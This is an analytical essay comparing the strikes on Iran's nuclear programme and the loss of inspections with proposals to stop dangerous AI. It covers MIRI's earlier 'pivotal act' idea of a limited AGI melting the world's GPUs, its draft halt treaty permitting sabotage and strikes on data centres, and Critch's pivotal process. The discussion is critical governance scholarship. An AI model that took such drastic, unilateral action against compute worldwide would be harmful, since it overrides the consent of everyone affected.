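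On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In November the agency suggested "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran's deputy foreign minister answered that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's conditions. On 1 December, The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) described a standoff with no negotiations under way.

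### What inspectors can account for

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the first attacks began. This included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, not far short of the 90% typical of weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that, or about 98%. The agency's usual yardstick is 25 kg of uranium-235 per weapon, so the 440.9 kg would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

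The agency aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of such material within a month. By November 2026 it had seen none of the stock for about seventeen months. It cannot say how much uranium Iran has, where it is, how many centrifuges Iran owns, or whether Iran has stopped enriching. In March the agency estimated that a little over 200 kg of the most enriched material was still at Isfahan. Satellites had spotted regular traffic there in February, around the tunnels Iran used to store it.

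The strikes nevertheless destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been working, according to Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged site since June 2025 (Business Standard, *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes*, 2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then director of American intelligence, had reached the same conclusion earlier in the year (NDTV, *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*, 2026). Anyone who thinks Iran was about to build a bomb can fairly count this as more than a year gained so far.

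Satellite images can show cranes at a known site but can't reveal a small workshop whose location is unknown. Iraq did not rebuild Osirak but started a secret programme instead. It is far too early to say whether Iran has done the same, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has not reported that it has. But with over 400 kg of highly enriched uranium unaccounted for, Iran would need a much smaller plant than Iraq did.

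The loss of inspectors also made it harder for the attackers to know when to stop. Donald Trump gave preventing an Iranian bomb as a main reason for the second war, although most experts thought Iran was years from having one and his own intelligence director saw no rebuilding. Regular inspections could have helped test the claim that Iran was close to a bomb, but there were none at the most important sites after June 2025. According to NDTV, Trump was considering further strikes in late 2026.

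### Whether approval would have helped

The Security Council approved none of these attacks. Political scientists have tried to measure how much its approval matters to the public, usually with survey experiments. Researchers describe an imaginary military operation to respondents and tell a randomly chosen half that the Security Council has authorised it, so any large difference in support between the halves is probably due to that information. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points, so an experiment this size can detect a ten-point effect but will often miss a three-point one.

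Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter (2004) had already found a difference of about this size without an experiment. When the United States used force, the president's approval rating rose by as many as nine points more if the Security Council backed the operation. But the council may tend to back operations that are popular for other reasons, a problem that randomising solves.

In experiments with American respondents, Joseph Grieco and colleagues (*Let's Get a Second Opinion*, 2011) found that people treat an international body's endorsement as independent advice, and that it matters most to those with little confidence in their president. In Japan, Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda (2015) found that authorisation increased support for American military action. Their results also suggest that people give some credit to a government that seeks authorisation and fails to get it. If so, an actor gains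 something from asking for consent even when it expects to be refused.

Public support for a strike depends on the target's form of government as well as on who approves it. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013) asked British and American respondents about attacking the nuclear sites of a country that was developing a bomb, and varied the description of the country. Support was about 13 points lower in Britain and 11 points lower in the United States when the country was a democracy. An attack on an autocracy could therefore be quite popular at home without anyone's authorisation.

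These results concern voters in the attacking country or its allies, whose support governments need for money, bases and patience. But legitimacy in Hurd's sense depends on whether the people under a rule accept it, and none of the surveys sampled the people who would have to open the tunnels at Isfahan. Respondents also face no consequences for their answers, and they may favour an authorised attack because they expect it to be cheaper or more likely to work, not because they think it rightful.

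Events in Iran show that a target can become less compliant without bystanders turning against the attackers. Nineteen members of the IAEA's board voted to find Iran in breach the day before Israel attacked. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 23 voted to refer it to the Security Council fifteen months and two bombing campaigns later, with China, Russia and Niger against. The board's membership had changed in between, so the larger vote doesn't prove that any member changed its mind, but the attacks clearly did not turn the board against the attackers. Between the two votes, inspectors lost almost all access to Iran's facilities.

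A Security Council mandate would not have guaranteed compliance either. In September 2025 the council's old resolutions ordering Iran to stop enriching came back into force under the terms of the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran called them "null and void", and Russia and China, which could veto any new punishment, opposed Iran's referral. The resolutions have had little effect without great-power agreement, whereas in 1991 a mandate backed by a victorious coalition got inspectors into Iraq.

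### What carries over to AI

Bombing a reactor or a centrifuge hall leaves much of the knowledge intact. Jafar's team could switch from plutonium to uranium because Iraq still had its physicists. Israel tried to deal with this in June 2025 by also killing a number of Iranian nuclear scientists. AI researchers who lost their chips would likewise still know how to train a model, and they have published much of what they know.

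The closest equivalent of Iran's missing uranium is a trained AI model, a file small enough to fit on a few hard drives. Inspectors can account for uranium by weighing it, because moving some leaves less in the old place, but a model can be copied any number of times. If an attack on a country's data centres drove out the people monitoring its AI, nobody could later establish by counting that the country had handed over every copy. The country would still need chips to run or improve the model, so destroying them would slow it down, much as losing its enrichment plants has presumably slowed Iran.

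A government that had lost one data centre to sabotage would probably hide the next, which could make a second attack harder to target. Inspectors would also start with less than they have in Iran. After the air strikes, Iran cut back its cooperation under an inspection agreement that had been in force since 1974, but the International Atomic Energy Agency still has access to the Bushehr nuclear plant, a legal right to inspect the other sites and a record of what was there before. No such system exists for AI, and a country would be less likely to join one after an attack.

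Unlike an air strike, a pivotal act is supposed to be total. Iraq could build a secret programme because Israel destroyed one reactor and then left. If Yudkowsky's machines melted every GPU and kept doing so, it would hardly matter that no government let inspectors in. The record of air strikes therefore doesn't refute the proposal to melt the world's chips. It is much stronger evidence against plans that resemble air strikes, such as a company hacking the rivals it knows about or a state sabotaging another's largest data centres.

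An actor that tried to stop every AI project would still need to check whether it had succeeded. The United States and Israel had excellent intelligence on Iran, complete control of the air and the International Atomic Energy Agency's records of nearly every kilogram of uranium, yet eighteen months after the strikes nobody outside Iran could say where the uranium was. An actor that feared even one surviving AI project could not accept that uncertainty, and would have to keep searching other countries, by force if necessary, until it was sure.

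## From a pivotal act to an agreed halt: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most closely associated with pivotal acts, began with the idea that a few people should build a world-changing AI themselves. It now wants almost the opposite, a treaty under which governments would agree to searches for AI projects in their countries. Such searches are much easier with a government's consent.

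### An institute that meant to build the AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem. He still expected the institute, or a group much like it, to build the AI. In a video posted in 2011, he explained, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

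He wanted that AI to follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they were smarter, better informed and more consistent. This is hypothetical consent, like the kind that lets a surgeon operate on an unconscious patient who would probably have agreed. But people could have answered for themselves, and the AI would have relied on a model of their improved selves instead of asking them. Anyone who objected would have had no way to show that the model was wrong.

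MIRI scaled back its ambitions in steps. In 2013 it rewrote its mission so that it would build such an AI only "as necessary", and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, hoped this would never happen. By the middle of the decade Yudkowsky preferred a limited AI that would do one large task, such as melting the GPUs, and leave the long-term future to humanity.

In December 2017 MIRI set out a version of this idea as a chain of eight steps. MIRI started from a good long-run future and worked backward, asking at each step what would most likely have to happen first. The steps led back through the end of the acute risk period and the limited AGI to a project whose developers could explain what all of its AGI-level computation was doing, and whose lead was long enough to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

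*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* responds to readers who thought the eight steps were MIRI's own plan. It explains that the steps described what would least surprise MIRI's staff if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. By 2017, then, MIRI expected another group to perform the pivotal act and hoped to make that group's job easier.

The discussion below the same post explains two of the conditions. "Trustworthy command" meant that everyone in charge understood the danger, and that managers without technical training would not interfere if the technical leaders had to delete the code. A "commitment to the common good" included enough moral humility not to rush into every idea that sounded good. The project's members apply both checks to themselves, so a project could pass them without consulting anyone outside it.

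In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new research private unless its staff explicitly chose to release it, a policy that *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* calls "nondisclosed-by-default". The staff worried that a better understanding of AI might also help others build more capable systems. The worry was sensible, but the policy meant that outsiders could no longer examine much of the institute's thinking. Staff also struggled to explain their wider strategy in public, and according to a comment under "Two clarifications", they had repeatedly failed to find wording they felt comfortable publishing.

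In December 2020 Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, wrote that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work and were still looking for a plan to replace it.

### The reasons for seeking a halt

In 2023, MIRI began seeking a halt and made policy and public communication its priorities. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained the following January that MIRI made the change because its staff had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had found the public and officials more willing to listen than they expected.

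Each reason had some evidence behind it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, which made the remaining time look shorter. Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking those present how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

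For Bourgon, a treaty had become the less hopeless option. He did not argue that it would have been wrong to impose a pivotal act on people who had not agreed to it, or that the actor would have struggled to govern afterwards. If somebody found a reliable way to align a limited AGI next year, the reasons he gave in 2024 would support a treaty much less and might favour going back to a pivotal act.

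MIRI's Technical Governance Team later made an argument closer to consent. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues defended in a 2026 conference paper. To the objection that a halt would help authoritarian governments, they replied that the present course is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it with minimal public oversight. This concern about legitimacy applies as much to a careful team performing a pivotal act as to a company chasing profit, although Scher and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

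### Whether the earlier plan was ever sound

Wei Dai, who asked Yudkowsky in 2021 what would happen to a team after it had melted the GPUs, thinks MIRI went wrong long before then. In 2025 he argued that its plan of about 2013, to build a world-altering friendly AI, was bad even given what people knew at the time. In his view, a small team would run into "illegible" safety problems, and even a conscientious team would not stop, because its members would not recognise them as problems. Dai had opposed the plan as early as 2004. He would have preferred to raise human intelligence, for example by selecting embryos, and to delay AI in the meantime.

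Dai also pointed to Yudkowsky's record. Yudkowsky had first expected a superintelligence to be moral automatically, then wanted to build one that would look after the whole future, and then settled on one that would perform a single task. Because the first two ideas had failed, Dai thought people should take seriously the chance that the third was also badly wrong.

Dai got a reply from someone who, by his account, had spent years working towards the third idea. They thought nobody should build AGI, but if somebody was going to build it anyway, it might be right to build it first, provided one really knew how to align it. They considered the limited AGI a bad plan because it was extremely difficult, though it could still be a good plan to carry out if many new insights somehow made it look safe and it survived thorough scrutiny. They compared the problem to cryptography, where many people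 are wrongly confident in codes they invented, yet experts can build systems that are probably quite secure.

The comparison is good, but it supports Dai's argument. Cryptographers trust a code largely because its inventor published it and strangers then spent years failing to break it. A team that kept its research private and had three months before its competitors caught up could not get that kind of scrutiny. Dai's argument is about competence, not permission, but it gives a practical reason to involve outsiders, who may notice what the team has missed. Officials, though, would probably find illegible problems even harder to see than the builders did, so a treaty helps with those problems mainly by giving researchers more time.

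Another participant rejected the comparison with companies such as OpenAI. They described their own race as cooperative, because they wanted to reach the goal quickly and didn't mind who got there. A rival would have trouble telling this apart from an ordinary race, much as OpenAI's founders could not be sure what Demis Hassabis intended.

### What the draft treaty would limit

Under the draft, the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably reach the present frontier in a couple of years. They want a halt that could last for decades, so they conclude it must cover every country.

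The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only approved methods |
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as self-driving cars or medicine |
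| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

The upper limit is strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the limit would allow, and by 2025 about thirty models had used more than ten times the limit. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

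To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, and move it to a site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect well-funded laboratories but hardly any households. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need a week of continuous work to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Anyone evading the training limits could not get far without waiting a very long time or using a cluster large enough to attract attention.

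The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine this arrangement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, the safe size for an unmonitored cluster would shrink at the same rate, from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and to a fifth of one H100 after four. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so after four years inspectors would have to monitor people's homes. The draft would therefore ban or control work on more efficient chips, on training spread across distant computers, and on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

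A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would register the chips, watch the factories that make new ones, and shut down any site whose use it could not verify. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services to monitor each other, and the agency could not withhold information from either. Researchers who used to do the banned work might have to give interviews to American and Chinese officials. Whistleblowers would get asylum, which is sensible because an insider may be the only person who knows about a secret training run on a military base.

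Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year in each country. But the treaty's Executive Council must approve each of these inspections by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could refuse an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies or on force.

### States that refuse

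A country that stayed out would lose access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. If there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, the members could impose sanctions, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort, which include sabotaging AI projects by hacking, seizing chips, and bombing data centres.

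The article also sets limits that unilateral plans usually lack. A state that attacks must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and it must end the operation once the threat is gone. Other members promise not to retaliate. In a post for the same team, Abecassis describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to alliances in which former enemies joined forces against an urgent common threat.

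But the draft lets a single member state decide that the evidence is credible and attack without anyone's approval. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. The council normally acts by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding that its own attack was unnecessary.

This brings the unilateralist's curse into a treaty meant to replace unilateral action. Suppose a country is not building superintelligence, and each member able to attack it has an independent 2% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. With two such members, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 4%, and with ten it is about 18%. If the United States and China both had to agree in advance, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall to 0.04%, but either could then protect a guilty ally by refusing. The members would share intelligence, which should reduce mistakes but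 could also spread one mistake to all of them. The draft could at least require a joint decision except in emergencies that leave no time for one.

Scher and colleagues list the June 2025 air strikes on Iran among the precedents for this article. They say their precedents show that governments can do such things, not that the results will be good. The strikes are a poor model for a treaty that depends on inspection, because Iran gave inspectors access to almost none of the bombed programme afterwards.

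A member can leave the treaty after twelve months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and after leaving it can still face a Protective Action. These terms make sense if one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. But a government that has consented to the treaty can hardly withdraw its consent, since leaving does not restore the freedom it had before it joined.

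### Whose consent is missing

The treaty depends on the United States and China, and neither has signed it. Scher and colleagues write that in mid-2025 neither country was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They think this would change if leaders understood the danger.

Even if both signed, other members would have little control over the rules. The two council members could amend any article between themselves, and the amendment would bind everyone. Other governments could send recommendations, which the council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues expect countries with leverage to negotiate for seats, and they leave the council's eventual membership open. They defend its small size by arguing that fewer vetoes allow faster changes. A laboratory in Brazil or Kenya might still need permission from an American and a Chinese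 inspector to train a medium-sized model, and its government might have no vote on that rule.

Countries that refuse to join would have no say. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. The draft suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material, without formally becoming a party.

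Citizens would consent only through their governments. American voters could elect leaders who opposed the treaty, but Chinese citizens could not. The draft would also outlaw some AI researchers' work. Its main precedent for compensating them is a centre set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs, but the draft does not promise AI researchers anything similar.

The draft might eventually meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the continuing consent of rights-respecting democracies, if most democracies joined willingly. It could not do so on the first day, because one of its two governing members would not be a democracy and no other country would have signed. A defender can reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave a few states a privileged position and now has 191 parties. Most of those states gave up something they might have wanted, and a small country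 with no AI industry would give up less under a halt. The hardest cases would be middle powers that could build advanced AI in a few years and have no seat on the council.

### Spreading the act over many hands

In June 2022, before MIRI changed course, Critch had proposed a different way to gain consent, which he called a pivotal process. For example, several states and companies would separately design, build and install the parts of his network of electromagnetic emitters. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the same network on everybody.

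In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argues that a shared pivotal process is safer than a unilateral act because the world changes a piece at a time, and easier because no single group alarms everyone else. He also considers how a plan to burn the world's GPUs would look to the head of the company, since staff willing to break into other firms for the greater good might one day leave with the AI on a memory stick and use it against their employer. He doesn't claim that a pivotal process will succeed.

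A defender of pivotal acts objected that a "safer" plan can mean one that is less likely to cause a disaster or one that is less likely to be followed by a disaster. In the early months of the Covid pandemic, American regulators blocked many tests, which prevented harm from bad tests but let the virus spread. The defender feared that committees and extra steps would similarly slow the most careful AI project while a careless one went ahead. This objection is serious if the process applies only to careful developers, but much weaker if it also stops careless ones.

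Yudkowsky thought a "world global dictatorship" would be behind the emitters, and reasonably asked whether it would use drones to kill political leaders who refused to have their countries' computers monitored. Another participant in the discussion noted that a non-nuclear pulse weapon probably needs an explosive warhead, so a false alarm would launch a missile, possibly at Russia or China. A third argued that inaccurate detectors would either shut down everything or miss the rogue AI. Accurate detectors would have to be built so well that they never needed updating, or be updated continually, which would give the AI a way to attack the updates.

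The treaty that Yudkowsky's own institute later drafted answers most of these questions. Two governments would run the system. They would monitor only large clusters of chips, at least while powerful AI still needs them. The treaty would allow sanctions, sabotage and air strikes but ban occupation and regime change. The draft is weakest on restraining the enforcers, because the two strongest members judge themselves. It is frightening in places, as Yudkowsky said any honest proposal would be, but people can read it and object to particular clauses before anybody enforces it.

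Spreading the decision among more people does not by itself make it legitimate, because everyone else still has no say. If five companies secretly divided up the work of melting the world's chips, a hospital that lost its scanners would have no more say than if one company had done it. Involving more people might prevent some mistakes, but secret cooperation could even make things worse, because nobody would know whom to blame.

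One participant in the arguments about early AI safety plans imagined two groups building an AI. In the first, several democracies build it together, with the usual lobbying and unfair bargains. In the second, rebel programmers build it in a basement and have it poll everyone on Earth, sending phones to those who lack them, and do whatever the majority wants. The participant asked which was more democratic and whether anyone would feel safe with either. The programmers consult far more people than the democracies do, but they choose the question, count the answers and can switch the AI off if they dislike the result, whereas voters can remove the democracies' governments.

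The legitimacy of a pivotal process depends on what the participating states can do. If each state installs the emitters under its own laws, can refuse part of the plan, and can have its courts review a mistaken shutdown, its citizens have some control over the people who operate the system. If the system fires into a country that never joined, that country is in the same position as the target of a unilateral act, however many states gave the order. The attack may still be justified, for instance if that country is days from building an AI that would kill everyone. Agreement among many states is some evidence that the justification is sound, because ten governments with different interests are less likely to deceive themselves than one.

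### How much agreement there was in late 2026

There is public support for stopping, though its depth is hard to judge. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. MIRI's explanation of January 2024 did not make public consent a requirement. A Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or never be built, while 5% wanted fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and its question mentioned none of the drawbacks, such as higher prices, inspections or a promise to bomb another country's data centre.

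Amodei and the company heads who endorsed his call for a slower pace did not commit to a halt. The Associated Press reported that in late September 2026 the heads of six technology companies joined Trump in signing a White House accord on superintelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Under it, companies would check themselves more carefully while continuing to build more capable AI. Trump said the same week that the United States was not going to put on the brakes, according to CBS News.

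Governments have gone a little further. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and regular talks that it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A new exchange was due by November.

This looks somewhat like the path MIRI proposed in May 2026 for reaching a treaty. In the first stage, the two countries promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts tracking its own chips and AI research. In the second, they open secure lines between senior AI and security officials and warn each other before major training runs. They negotiate mutually verifiable limits only after these two stages. The September channel resembles part of the second stage, but it doesn't limit anyone's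 training.

Barnett and Scher favour building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work if governments later decide to. MIRI had already named this in 2024 as the best goal if governments would not agree to stop. It requires less consent than a halt, because a government can count its chips and write emergency laws while still hoping to win the race. But a government that knows where all its country's chips are can also use that knowledge to concentrate them in its own project, a risk that a halt does not carry. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to agree on who may inspect the switch well before they agreed on when to use it.
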